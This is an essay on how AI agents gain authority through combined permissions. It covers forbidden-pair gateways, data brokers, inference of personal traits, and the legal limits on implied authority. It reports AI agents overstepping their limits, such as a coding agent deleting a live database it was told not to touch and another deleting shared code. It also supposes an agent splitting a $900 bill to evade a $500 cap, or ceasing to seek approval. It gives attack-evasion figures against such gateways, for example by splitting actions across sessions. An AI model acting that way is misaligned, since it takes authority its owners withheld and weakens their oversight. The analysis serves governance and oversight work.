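Combining two scopes leaves only the permissions that appear in both, but keeps every prohibition that appears in either. A gateway outside the language model records what the agents have done in the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential files or to email outsiders, but not both.

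Muruaga proves that if every prohibited outcome requires both actions of at least one forbidden pair in X, no sequence of permitted actions can produce such an outcome. Any sequence that did would contain both actions of a forbidden pair, and the gateway would have refused the later action because the earlier one was already in the record.

Muruaga's result assumes that the list of forbidden pairs is complete and does not change during the session. It also assumes that the gateway decides on one action at a time, since otherwise two actions could pass together before either entered the record. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) identifies the adequacy of the list and the one-at-a-time rule as the conditions on this result. Forbidding pairs is not always enough, because an agent can copy a confidential file into an ordinary internal document and then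 share that document. Muruaga therefore adds a list of longer forbidden sequences.

In a public set of simulated attacks, all 544 attempts to steal data succeeded without the check, and none succeeded when the check used the full list of eight forbidden pairs. Removing one pair let 39.9% succeed. The check can't stop attacks that need only one permitted action, and 60.4% of the attempts at direct harm in the same set still succeeded.

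Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, the protection lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. Completion fell most for banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0% under the strict settings. These figures are for Muruaga's whole system, which also checks identity, spending limits and relevance to the task, so composition closure alone would presumably lower completion less.

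*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test that isolates the value of keeping a total. A calendar assistant was given a limit on how much of the calendar it could disclose over a whole task. Without a guard, the open model Qwen3-30B went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced that to 20, while a guard that added up the disclosures reduced it to zero and blocked no harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never went over the limit even without a guard, so not every agent will exploit the gap left by checking actions one at a time.

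Muruaga's method also makes the counting problem more manageable. The 32 tools in the office tests form 496 pairs, but their eight action types form only 28. Muruaga started from the outcomes to prevent, worked back to the actions each would need, and arrived at seven forbidden pairs and eight longer sequences. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, consider it infeasible to list everything an agent may do and prefer to restrict resources, for instance by letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets. Grouping tools into types avoids part of their objection but loses detail. Of the 18 attacks that got past Muruaga's system in one set of 609 tests, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task.

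The loss of detail would matter a lot at the catering firm. If the owner forbade the pair "add a supplier" and "pay an invoice", an agent that added a genuine supplier in the morning couldn't pay anyone for the rest of the session. A fraudulent company could still be added in one session and paid in another, as happened with the $480 bill two weeks later. In Muruaga's system, the task description can also lift the ban on a pair if it expressly authorises both types of action, as the owner's instructions do. The looser rule for clerks, which follows each supplier from approval to payment, fits the firm better than a ban on combining two types of action.

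### When a second agent counts as a second person

The owner could instead have a different agent handle the payments. Whether this separates the duties depends on what each agent can do without the other. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this by listing 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and finding the smallest groups of participants (people or models) that can bring about each one.

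They found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can bring about 597 of the outcomes in the modes that require approval, but 279 of these need a second participant, either the user or a model that reviews requests. In the mode called Full Access, it can bring about all 599 alone. Full Access therefore adds only two outcomes but raises the share that Codex can bring about alone from 53% to 100%. An owner who kept only a list of capabilities would see almost no change between the modes.

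Some restrictions had no effect on this measure. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that blocks its main agent from editing files in the normal way. The agent can still change files by running commands or by passing the work to a helper, so the planning mode and the ordinary mode allow the same 537 outcomes.

Chen and colleagues distinguish separation, where an added agent has to take part, from replication, where it becomes one more holder of the same power. If the catering firm's second agent pays whatever the first one forwards to it, the second agent gives the owner no real check. Parisel's test for groups of agents would flag this pair because one can approve what the other does and either of them can influence the other, even if each has modest permissions.

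Another reason to doubt that two agents are as good as two clerks is that Clark and Wilson's scheme depends on fraud requiring a conspiracy, which is risky and hard to arrange. Two copies of one model can make the same mistake about the same invoice without conspiring. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture", in which many agents depend on a few underlying models and fail together. Chen and colleagues count a reviewing model as a full participant, which is right for measuring who has to take part but gives little indication of how often the reviewer would object.

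### Constitutional cases about combined features

Chen and colleagues trace their concern to James Madison, who warned in 1788 against a "gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department". American courts have since had to decide whether arrangements that are lawful separately can be unlawful together.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that Congress had created to supervise auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for serious failings. Earlier decisions had upheld a single layer of such protection, but the Court held, five to four, that two layers together left the President with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue.

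Justice Breyer's dissent argued that the second layer added nothing. If the President wants a board member gone and the commissioners do not, their own job protection already lets them refuse, so the member's protection makes no difference. The majority answered that when the commissioners can remove a board member only for cause, the President can't hold them fully accountable for what the board does, the way he can for their other work.

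Three years later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied similar reasoning in *Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation*. Congress had told Amtrak, the passenger railway, to write performance standards jointly with a government agency. The standards affected the freight companies whose tracks Amtrak uses, and an arbitrator could settle disagreements between Amtrak and the agency. Private parties may help draft rules, and rules may sometimes depend on their consent, but the court held that Congress could not combine such features just because each was acceptable alone.

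The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 because Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose. The D.C. Circuit struck down the scheme again in 2016, mainly because it let a company with its own commercial interests regulate its rivals. In 2018 the same court removed only the arbitration clause and upheld the rest, because the agency could then block any standard it disliked.

*Free Enterprise Fund* survives, but the Supreme Court has limited how far its reasoning extends. In 2024 another appeals court struck down a telephone subsidy programme because Congress had delegated power to a federal agency that then relied on a private company. The court did not decide whether either delegation was unlawful alone. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), explaining that the two layers in *Free Enterprise Fund* compounded each other because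 both restricted the President's power of removal. Rules on delegation to agencies and rules on delegation to private companies protect against different dangers, so combining two weak objections did not make a strong one. *Seila Law* (2020) also made single layers less secure by holding that even one was unlawful for an agency with a single director, and where one layer is unlawful, the harm does not depend on a combination.

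These cases are about public officials and give no rule for a private firm, but the reason for the 2025 decision is a useful guide to which pairs of grants deserve a closer look. Adding suppliers and paying invoices can compound because both affect who receives the firm's money, while ranking applicants and paying invoices mostly don't compound. The guide would miss some cases. Paying invoices affects the firm's money and writing the report affects what the owner knows, yet together they let an agent misspend money and hide it. Auditors handle that problem with a separate rule that whoever handles the money should not also keep the books.

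### Whether authority can have a budget

A list of forbidden combinations covers only those someone thought to forbid. A privacy budget instead limits the total information leaked by any mixture of releases, and a similar budget for authority would be attractive. Muruaga and Parisel each propose what they call a budget, but neither compares it to differential privacy.

Muruaga's delegation budget sets six ceilings for a session: the length of the chain of agents, the total "blast radius" (a score for possible damage), the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, movement between domains, and computing cost. Whatever an agent has used counts against the ceilings of its sub-agents. Muruaga proves that the set of resources within reach can never grow along the chain, because each sub-agent starts with no more resources, no higher ceilings and no less usage than the agent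 above it.

The first of the three conditions behind the privacy theorems is a worst-case measure for each release. Researchers can prove the value of ε for a method of publishing, whereas administrators assign Muruaga's damage scores, by rating each resource from 0 to 1 and applying the default formula

blast = 0.4 × (how many people or systems it affects) + 0.4 × (how hard it is to undo) + 0.2 × (how sensitive the data are).

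In Muruaga's illustration, sending an external email scores 0.78 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72. If the three weights were equal, the record would score higher, at about 0.77 compared with about 0.73 for the email. Both sets of weights satisfy Muruaga's rules. Choosing a total privacy budget, ε, also takes judgement, but ε then limits how far anyone's odds can move, whereas a total blast radius of 1.5 has no comparable meaning.

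A worst-case measure of a permission would have to hold whatever else the agent can do. The $500 ceiling meets that requirement, but permission to add suppliers has no such measure, because it could lead to large losses if the agent can also make payments and none if it can't.

The theorems also need a rule for adding the measures. Muruaga's system adds them up, but only until the session ends. The gateway stopped 23 of 24 attempts to reach a prohibited outcome, and the one it let through was split between two sessions. Companies have reset privacy budgets too. Jun Tang and colleagues reported in 2017 that Apple's system allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 and renewed that allowance every day. Such a reset doesn't undo what a company has already learned. For payments, a monthly reset makes sense if the owner reads the bank statement before the next month begins. But a supplier added in one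 session stays on the list after the count resets to zero for the next.

Parisel's budget limits the greatest distance between any two actions that an agent can perform or reach through other agents, not the total across its permissions. Distance depends mostly on how far apart the resources sit in the organisation. In a worked example with a limit of 0.5, an agent that can write audit evidence and read legal files, which belong to different branches of the company, scores 0.875 and fails. Two sensitive resources within one small finance unit score only about 0.014. The catering fraud combined access to a supplier list and a payment system, which usually sit in the same accounts department, so the budget would probably allow that pair. Even a hundred permissions inside that department would score no more than the two farthest apart. When a single agent can both approve and use the same access,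 Parisel reports a separation-of-duties problem, but only if the firm has recorded that one power unlocks the other.

The remaining condition is that someone sees every release. Muruaga's guarantees assume that every action passes through one gateway, which a large company might manage. At the catering firm, the email service, the accounting program and the company card each have separate permissions, and no one has a complete list. Tomašev and colleagues say that organisations should be able to verify mathematically, before deploying agents, that the combined effect of many permissions respects their safety rules. They suggest writing the permissions as code so that software can check them. That would help a firm that keeps all its permissions in one place, but they give no unit for adding up different kinds of permission.

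A single budget for authority therefore doesn't work the way a privacy budget does. Separate limits on things with natural units, such as dollars spent, messages sent or files deleted, do work and are worth having, but they don't measure how much control an agent has gained.

### Influence over what people read and think

Even a perfect list of forbidden pairs of permissions would not work well for the catering firm's monthly report. To mislead the owner, an agent needs permission to read the accounts and write the report. An honest agent needs the same two permissions, so banning the pair would prevent honest reporting as well as deception.

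In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a user lets an assistant share which hours are free but not why the others are busy. The assistant offers a colleague ten o'clock when a busy hour holds an ordinary meeting and eleven o'clock when it holds a confidential interview. Both hours are free, but the choice between them depends on the secret, and nobody can see this from one conversation. Pandey and colleagues want to enforce the rule that two runs must produce the same disclosure if they differ only in facts that the user didn't authorise the assistant to use. They prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violations of this rule, because a violation is a difference between two runs.

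Nine language models judged such an assistant's actions one by one in 30 trials each. Eight never objected, and the ninth objected about as rarely as it did to harmless behaviour. When the same models saw both runs together, eight caught the problem every time and the other caught it in 17 of the 30 trials.

The owner could use the same method on the report. The agent would write it twice, from two copies of the accounts that differ only in whether the owner or the agent chose a certain supplier. If the supplier looks better in the version where the agent chose it, the agent may be favouring its own choices, although the owner would have to repeat the test to rule out chance. Pandey and colleagues also describe how to prevent the problem by producing each disclosure from the authorised facts alone. For the firm, this would mean having the report written by a system that can't see who chose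 the suppliers.

Both remedies require someone to specify in advance which facts may affect the result. Pandey and colleagues accept that this can take substantial human judgement even for ordinary office tasks. Specifying the facts is fairly easy for a report on suppliers, which should reflect prices and late deliveries but not the agent's own part in choosing the suppliers. It is much harder for a daily news summary, because the agent ought to select stories that interest the reader, but its earlier selections have partly shaped those interests.

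## How profiles become decisions, and how agents infer their own authority

The catering firm's agent ranks job applicants but doesn't hire them. But if the owner only ever interviews the top three, the agent has already rejected everyone else. Data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it or profiles built from it, have long had similar influence. They seldom lend money or sell insurance themselves, but lenders and insurers act on what they supply.

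### From a car's brakes to an insurance premium

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered nine data brokers to explain how they worked. The FTC (2014) found that one of them held 700 billion pieces of data and that another added more than 3 billion a month. The brokers drew on shop purchases, warranty registrations, magazine subscriptions and social media, largely without people's knowledge. Seven of the nine had shared data with another broker in the study, so anyone tracing a fact to its source might have to go through several companies.

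A broker then has to decide which records belong to the same person, and can get this wrong. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, once compared only first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked thousands of people as possible matches. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, whose lawsuit reached the Supreme Court in 2021. *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, by the legal scholars Angel and Calo, mentions a renter who lost an apartment because screening software had pulled in the criminal records of women with different middle names, races and birth dates.

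Next, the broker sorts people into groups called segments, which customers can buy. One segment in the FTC's study, "Rural Everlasting", covered single people over 66 with little education and few assets. Another, "Urban Scramble", had a high concentration of low-income Latinos and African Americans. Few people tell a broker they are poor, so the broker has to infer it from other data.

A score goes further and estimates how likely one person is to behave in a certain way. In an invented example, a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a driver will make an insurance claim this year, which is a 10% chance. If frequent hard braking doubles the odds and late-night driving multiplies them by 1.5, they become 3 to 9, or 25%. Together, two habits that are each weak evidence on their own have more than doubled the estimated risk. Many scoring models combine facts this way.

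According to a complaint the FTC announced in January 2025, General Motors (GM) recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, and logged some drivers' locations every three seconds. It sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set rates and refuse cover. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) names LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk as brokers of the data. GM had often presented the feature that collected it as a way for drivers to assess their own habits, and some didn't know they had signed up. One customer complained to GM that "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company".

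The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2026, bars GM from giving such data to reporting agencies for five years and, for twenty years, requires it to get drivers' consent. Beyond insurance, the FTC has asked Delta, Uber, Target and other companies how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' pay, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*.

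The company that builds a profile may not know what a buyer will do with it. The FTC gives the example of a segment called "Biker Enthusiasts", which a seller could use to offer someone a discount on a motorcycle and an insurer could use to treat them as reckless. Profiles can also be very cheap. Datamasters, a Texas broker, offered 219 million records for $9,500, or about 23,000 records per dollar, PPC Land reports. Its lists included 435,245 people with Alzheimer's disease and 133,142 people under addiction headings, and it advertised 3,370 models for predicting what consumers would do. California fined it $45,000 in December 2025 for failing to register as a data broker, not for selling the lists.

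### What a deletion request can reach

Registration connects a broker to California's new deletion system, created under the state's Delete Act. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, explains the steps in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). A resident enters details such as a name, phone number and email address, and the system turns them into hashes, scrambled codes that are always the same for the same input. Brokers download the codes, scramble their own records the same way and look for matches. A broker that finds a match must delete what it holds on that person within 45 days, with some exemptions, and must delete it again if it later reacquires the data.

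A hash changes completely when one letter of the input changes, so a broker with an old email address or a misspelt name may find no match. When the details fit several people, the broker may keep the data but can no longer sell it.

Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026. By early October, more than 550,000 people, about 1.4% of the state's population, had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). At least one broker had deleted data on 99% of them, and at least a hundred brokers had done so for 70%. Mondaq notes that the penalty for ignoring requests is up to $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored all 550,000 for one day could in theory be fined up to $110 million. The agency also pursues brokers that stay outside the system. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists six companies in Delete Act cases between June and August 2026.

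These are good results for a system a few months old, but the exemptions are large. Brokers don't have to delete information from public records, the kind of material that worried the Supreme Court when the FBI compiled it into rap sheets. The Delete Act also exempts data covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs reports used for credit, insurance and hiring. That law instead lets people see their file, dispute errors, and learn which agency supplied a report that led to a refusal.

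Outside California, the FTC mostly proceeds company by company. A proposed settlement in May 2026 would stop the broker Kochava from selling data tied to sensitive locations without people's consent, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) reports. An article on Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, objects that the settlement doesn't ban Kochava from using such data. As a result, a company that can't sell a record of someone's clinic visits may still be able to sell a conclusion it drew from them.

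### Traits that people never disclosed

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel gave the classic demonstration that companies can draw such conclusions, using the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. They reduced a table of users and Likes to 100 underlying patterns and fitted a simple statistical model to these. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. The figure was 85% for a Democrat and a Republican, and 60% for someone whose parents had separated before he or she turned 21 and someone whose parents had not. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model must have relied mostly on less obvious clues.

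The 88% makes a guess about any one person look more reliable than it is, because it was measured on pairs of one gay man and one straight man. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 50 are gay, and the gay and straight men's scores form two bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that correctly flags 25 of the 50 gay men would also flag about 46 of the 950 straight men, so nearly two-thirds of the men flagged would be straight. An advertiser can tolerate that error rate, but in a country that punishes homosexuality, being flagged could be disastrous for a man whether or not he is gay.

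Kosinski's team needed thousands of labelled profiles to train its model, but Robin Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that a language model can infer personal traits without any. They gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, income and location. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, the model infers that a commuter lives in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning at junctions. The guesses were scored against the judgements of careful human readers, who could also be wrong, so the 85% partly measures agreement with those readers.

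Later results vary a lot by trait. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT models estimate personality from Facebook posts, and the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire scores, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. Location is much easier to infer, and Weidi Luo and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 could place 60% of their test photographs to within a mile. All these models are now old. Iyyer's 2026 finding that a current model can identify who wrote most of a large set of anonymous reviews suggests that inferring someone's city or job has also become easier. Personality may stay hard to infer because posts contain less evidence about it.

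Brokers and AI companies also deal with each other. California brokers must declare each year whether they shared data with generative AI developers, governments, or police, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

### When a score counts as a decision

European data-protection law gives people more control over the data they supply than over what others conclude from that data. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) therefore proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to show why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the data and method are reliable. The person could challenge the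 inference afterwards.

The test is stricter than an accuracy requirement. A lender might prove that people who shop at a certain discount store default more often, and still fail to show that this is an acceptable reason to refuse a particular customer. This strictness is also the proposal's weakness, because somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and regulators in different countries will probably disagree.

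The EU's Court of Justice approached the problem differently in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not disclose how it weighted the facts behind the score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because it only calculated the score and the lender decided whether to lend.

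The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could point to the employee who signed the refusal, SCHUFA could point to the lender, and the applicant would get no useful explanation from either, since the lender often doesn't know how the agency calculated the number. Companies can still produce such scores under one of the exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises the decision, provided that they protect the person's interests. In February 2025, in a case about a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system actually used their data.

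The SCHUFA ruling is about credit scores, but its reasoning is the best legal model I know of for how an inference becomes authority. Nobody gave SCHUFA the power to refuse loans. It acquired something close to that power because lenders routinely followed its scores, and the Court considered that practice rather than SCHUFA's formal role. The same reasoning can be applied to the catering firm's sixth grant, ranking applicants. Officially the agent only advises, but if the owner draws strongly on the ranking, the agent is choosing whom to reject.

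An owner may follow every ranking because the rankings are good, so a record of agreement doesn't show how much power the agent has. A better check would be for the owner to read ten applications without seeing the ranking, choose three, and compare them with the agent's top three. If the choices differ a lot, and the owner normally follows the agent, the agent's view has been replacing the owner's.

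### Kafka's court and Orwell's police state

People usually picture a privacy violation as someone uncovering a secret, which describes neither Ramirez's false match nor the GM drivers' premiums. Solove criticizes this picture in *The Digital Person* (2004). People tend to think of privacy through George Orwell's *1984*, where an all-powerful state watches its citizens to crush them. But the companies that build profiles have no central command and mostly want to sell things. They collect data as quietly as they can, because customers who felt watched would be harder to collect from, and much of the data isn't intimate.

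Solove thinks Franz Kafka's *The Trial* fits better. Its hero learns that he is under arrest but not why. A court keeps a file on him that he can't read, and officials he can't identify use it to decide his fate. They don't need to hate him to do this. On Solove's account, the harm is that a careless and unaccountable bureaucracy makes important decisions about people from files they can't see or answer. He adds that many companies contribute to this harm through steps that are individually small and innocuous.

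The comparison with Kafka is strongest where people don't know that a file exists, as with many of the GM drivers. It is weaker for an ordinary credit report, which Americans can obtain and dispute. But the right to correct facts in a file doesn't include a right to contest the score, and people can read their file and still not know how it was evaluated.

If Solove is right, the harm was always one of power, so the argument can be applied to AI agents without finding a counterpart to a secret. It concerns decisions people cannot challenge, as when the catering firm's agent drops a supplier from the approved list without giving a reason, or ranks an applicant fourth. The supplier and the applicant are in the position of Kafka's hero, regardless of what information the agent has about them or how accurate its judgement is.

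Unlike the people subject to an agent's authority, its owner can ask for the list, read the rules and dismiss the agent. The owner is more like the head of a court who has lost track of what the clerks are doing. The Kafka argument is therefore a strong reason to worry about the people subject to the agent's authority and a weaker reason to worry about its owner. The second reason becomes stronger as the agent takes over the reports that the owner would rely on to notice a problem.

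### Whether "privacy" is the right word

One could object that an argument about power doesn't belong to privacy theory. Angel and Calo make a similar objection to Solove's taxonomy, which they argue has led scholars to count something as a privacy problem whenever enough of the right people discuss it as one. They think such a broad label lets a sceptical court dismiss a harm as a mere privacy matter, "obscuring the true value at stake", and also hides conflicts between values. For instance, checking an algorithm for racial bias may require data on race that a privacy rule would withhold. They cite Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued in 2013 that privacy controls don't address the unfairness of sorting people into segments.

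Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that narrow definitions have done the real damage. In the TransUnion case, one of his examples, the Supreme Court refused to let people sue over the false terrorist label if TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone. Solove thinks the Court missed the harm because it looked only for disclosure, though whether an unused file can harm anyone is disputed. He accepts that many cases are "blended privacy problems", partly about privacy and partly about fairness or something else. In his view, calling one a privacy problem just means that it resembles other privacy problems closely enough for their solutions to be worth trying.

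Solove also says that he can't think of a case in which a broad idea of privacy led to less protection, and that Angel and Calo give none. This isn't quite fair, since they do mention *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision in which the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and noted that the Constitution doesn't mention privacy. Feminist scholars had warned for decades that equality would be a firmer basis for the right. But the same majority also rejected the equality argument, so relying on equality instead would probably not have saved the right. Solove seems to have the stronger argument about the practical consequences for privacy law.

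For AI authority, I side more with Angel and Calo, because calling a problem "privacy" suggests privacy law's remedies, such as consent, secrecy and deletion. If the catering firm's agent has too much control over hiring, deleting the applicants' data would only make the decisions harder to review. More useful remedies would be a duty to give reasons, a person who can reverse the result, and a record of who decided what. Solove supports remedies of this general kind too, so the choice of word need not matter to a careful reader of *The Digital Person*, though it may well matter to a manager who hands the problem to the privacy department.

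### An agent that stops asking

An agent that works for someone long enough builds up a profile of that person. Suppose the catering firm's agent at first asks before each order of flour or butter. After fifty approvals it can predict the answer, so it stops asking and places the orders. The agent now makes a decision that it used to leave to the owner, though the owner has given it no new authority.

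In the broker's case, the harm depends on someone acting on a derived fact without checking it with the person concerned. The agent does the same once it stops asking its owner, but not while it only drafts a suggested answer that the owner actually reads.

High overall accuracy is a poor defence for letting an agent predict a user's permission instead of asking for it. According to Anthropic's figures, users of its coding agent reject about 3% of individual permission requests. A program that always predicted "yes" would be right about 97% of the time, but it would carry out every action that a user would have refused. A better measure is the share of refusals that the agent can predict.

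A small calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Say a purchase is worth $100 to the firm if the owner would want it and costs $1,000 if not, and there is a 3% chance that the owner would not. Then the average results are:

- buying without asking: 0.97 × $100 − 0.03 × $1,000 = $67;
- asking first, and buying only if the owner agrees: 0.97 × $100 = $97.

Asking is worth $30, far more than a minute of the owner's time. But if the agent wrongly believes that the chance of a refusal is 0.1%, it will value the question at only $1 and may well skip it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a general version of this problem, in which a machine has a reason to leave the decision to a rational human only while it is uncertain what the human wants. An agent that is sure of its profile of the owner therefore has no reason to check, even when the profile is wrong.

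Once the agent stops asking for approval, it no longer learns from the owner's refusals. If the owner decides in March to buy only from local farms, the agent won't discover the change that way. Asking about one in twenty orders, chosen at random, would fix much of this with few interruptions. After 45 orders, the chance that the agent had still not asked would be about 10%.

### An agent that reads permission into earlier grants

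Sometimes an agent infers that it already has permission. Human agents often do this, and the law allows it within limits. Section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a widely used summary of US agency law, describes those limits. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct express or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them at the time. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. If not, the standard is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would conclude, given the duty of loyalty to the principal.

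*Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*, a 1990 Kentucky case, shows how far an agent's implied authority can extend. A church hired Bill Hogan to paint its building. An elder suggested another man as a helper but didn't insist. Hogan brought in his brother Sam, as he had on earlier jobs for the church, and half an hour later Sam fell off a ladder and broke his arm. The court held that Hogan had implied authority to hire his brother, partly because the church had let him do so before, so Sam could claim compensation as the church's employee.

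So authority can grow without any new grant, because what a principal has tolerated becomes evidence of what the principal permits. The agent's total authority may then exceed the seven grants on the catering firm's list. Suppose the agent, which is allowed to answer suppliers, agrees to a delivery time, then to a small price rise, then to a minimum monthly order. If the owner knows about each step and doesn't object, the agent has a fair argument that it may agree to similar terms again. If the owner knows only what the agent puts in the monthly report, silence is much weaker evidence, because the owner can't have tolerated steps the report left out.

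Section 2.02 would also rule out some tempting inferences. If the agent may pay invoices under $500 and a supplier sends a bill for $900, the agent could reason that the owner wants suppliers paid on time and make two payments of $450. But the agent knows what the limit is for, and the owner's known meaning overrides any interpretation of the owner's goals. The section doesn't legally bind the agent, because the Restatement's comments treat a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, but it is still a sensible standard to build into such a tool.

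AI agents don't yet meet that standard reliably. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database after he repeatedly told it not to change anything. No theory of implied authority could excuse this, since he had expressly forbidden it. The incidents Anthropic described in March 2026 are closer to the problem of agents inferring their own authority. In one, its coding agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction. Anthropic attributed such incidents to the model being overeager to finish the job. A second model that checks each action for this kind of overreach missed 17% of 52 real examples. The sample is small, and because Anthropic chose cases that had gone wrong, the figure doesn't show how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

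When an agent infers that it may sign a contract, its principal's answer determines whether the act is authorised. The principal can even approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, and so make it valid. If a data broker infers that someone has diabetes, asking the person can reveal a mistake, but their answer doesn't change whether they are ill. A broker also usually has no relationship with the people in its files, while an agent can ask its principal in seconds. Wrong inferences about authority should therefore be much easier to correct than wrong inferences about people, as long as the agent asks.

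The agent has to ask before it acts, however. If the catering firm's agent emails a flour mill to accept a one-year contract, the owner can refuse to ratify it the next morning. But the mill has dealt with this agent for months on the owner's instructions, and if it reasonably believed that the agent could agree to such terms, the firm may still be bound by the contract.

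## Contextual integrity and authority used outside its setting

The catering firm's agent emailed the flour mill for months without doing harm, because the emails were about deliveries. The same ability to email became dangerous once the agent used it to accept a one-year contract. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, built her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, around this kind of change, though she writes about information rather than authority. Under the theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting. A doctor may share a diagnosis with a nurse but not with the patient's employer, and this judgment doesn't require deciding whether diagnoses are "private" in general.

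### Five parameters and a procedure

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, started with two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution cover where the information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates the first with medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary.

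Her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, which the university technology consortium Internet2 excerpts at length, describes an informational norm by five parameters:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information moves.

Transmission principles include confidentiality, need, legal compulsion, purchase and consent. The law compels taxpayers to report their earnings to the tax office, and this flow of information breaks no norm. Privacy notices on websites deal almost entirely with consent. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, objects that under this approach, any practice is acceptable as long as the company gives notice and people can refuse.

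To judge a new practice, Nissenbaum compares the five parameters before and after it. A street camera, for example, removes reciprocity, which used to be the transmission principle. People on the street could see any passer-by who saw them, but they can't see who watches the footage. The camera therefore changes the flow of information even if, as its defenders may argue, any passer-by could already see the people there.

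A change in any parameter that breaks an established norm is a prima facie violation, which puts the burden of proof on the practice's defenders. To decide whether the practice is justified anyway, one asks how it affects freedom, fairness and the balance of power, and then whether it serves the purposes of the setting. For example, doctors depart from strict confidentiality when they report certain infectious diseases to public health officials. In the book, Nissenbaum accepts this because it supports the values of health care itself, not because the public's interests simply outweigh the patient's.

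### How combining data breaks the norms

Nissenbaum rejects the idea that information shared with one person is "up for grabs", which would imply that a data broker is no worse than a village gossip. The recipient is one of the five parameters, so selling a fact to a broker creates a new flow that needs its own justification. Suppose a pharmacist knows what medicine someone takes, their gym records how often they visit, and their employer knows about their sick days. Each fact is harmless largely because of who has it and what they may do with it, and a broker that buys all three takes them out of those settings.

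The explanation gets harder when no one new receives any information. A shop that infers a customer's pregnancy from her purchases already had those purchases on file. Only the type of information has changed, from groceries to health. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which companies infer higher-order data from lower-order data, and asks whether the norms for the lower-order data are adequate for the data inferred from it.

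In the example of Ana's and Ben's medical tests, a stranger might have Ana's permission to know her result and a good reason to know whether the two results differ. Neither flow breaks a norm, but together they let the stranger work out Ben's result, which normally requires Ben's consent. Contextual integrity can explain this harm if the derived fact counts as a separate flow, but a reviewer still has to realise that someone could derive it.

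Nissenbaum sees a greater problem at the bottom of the chain. A single mouse click or pair of GPS coordinates seems meaningless on its own, so no norm refers to it, and companies can collect enormous amounts of such data without violating any norm.

### An insurance form with no improper step

The cancer survivor whose chatbot helped with an insurance form is a hard case for the theory as well as the law. KC and colleagues use contextual integrity to explain the harm, but applying its five parameters to one step at a time reveals surprisingly little. The survivor, for example, is the subject at every step.

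| Step | Sender and recipient | Information | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | survivor to chatbot | fear that the cancer will return | the survivor wants support and has switched memory on |
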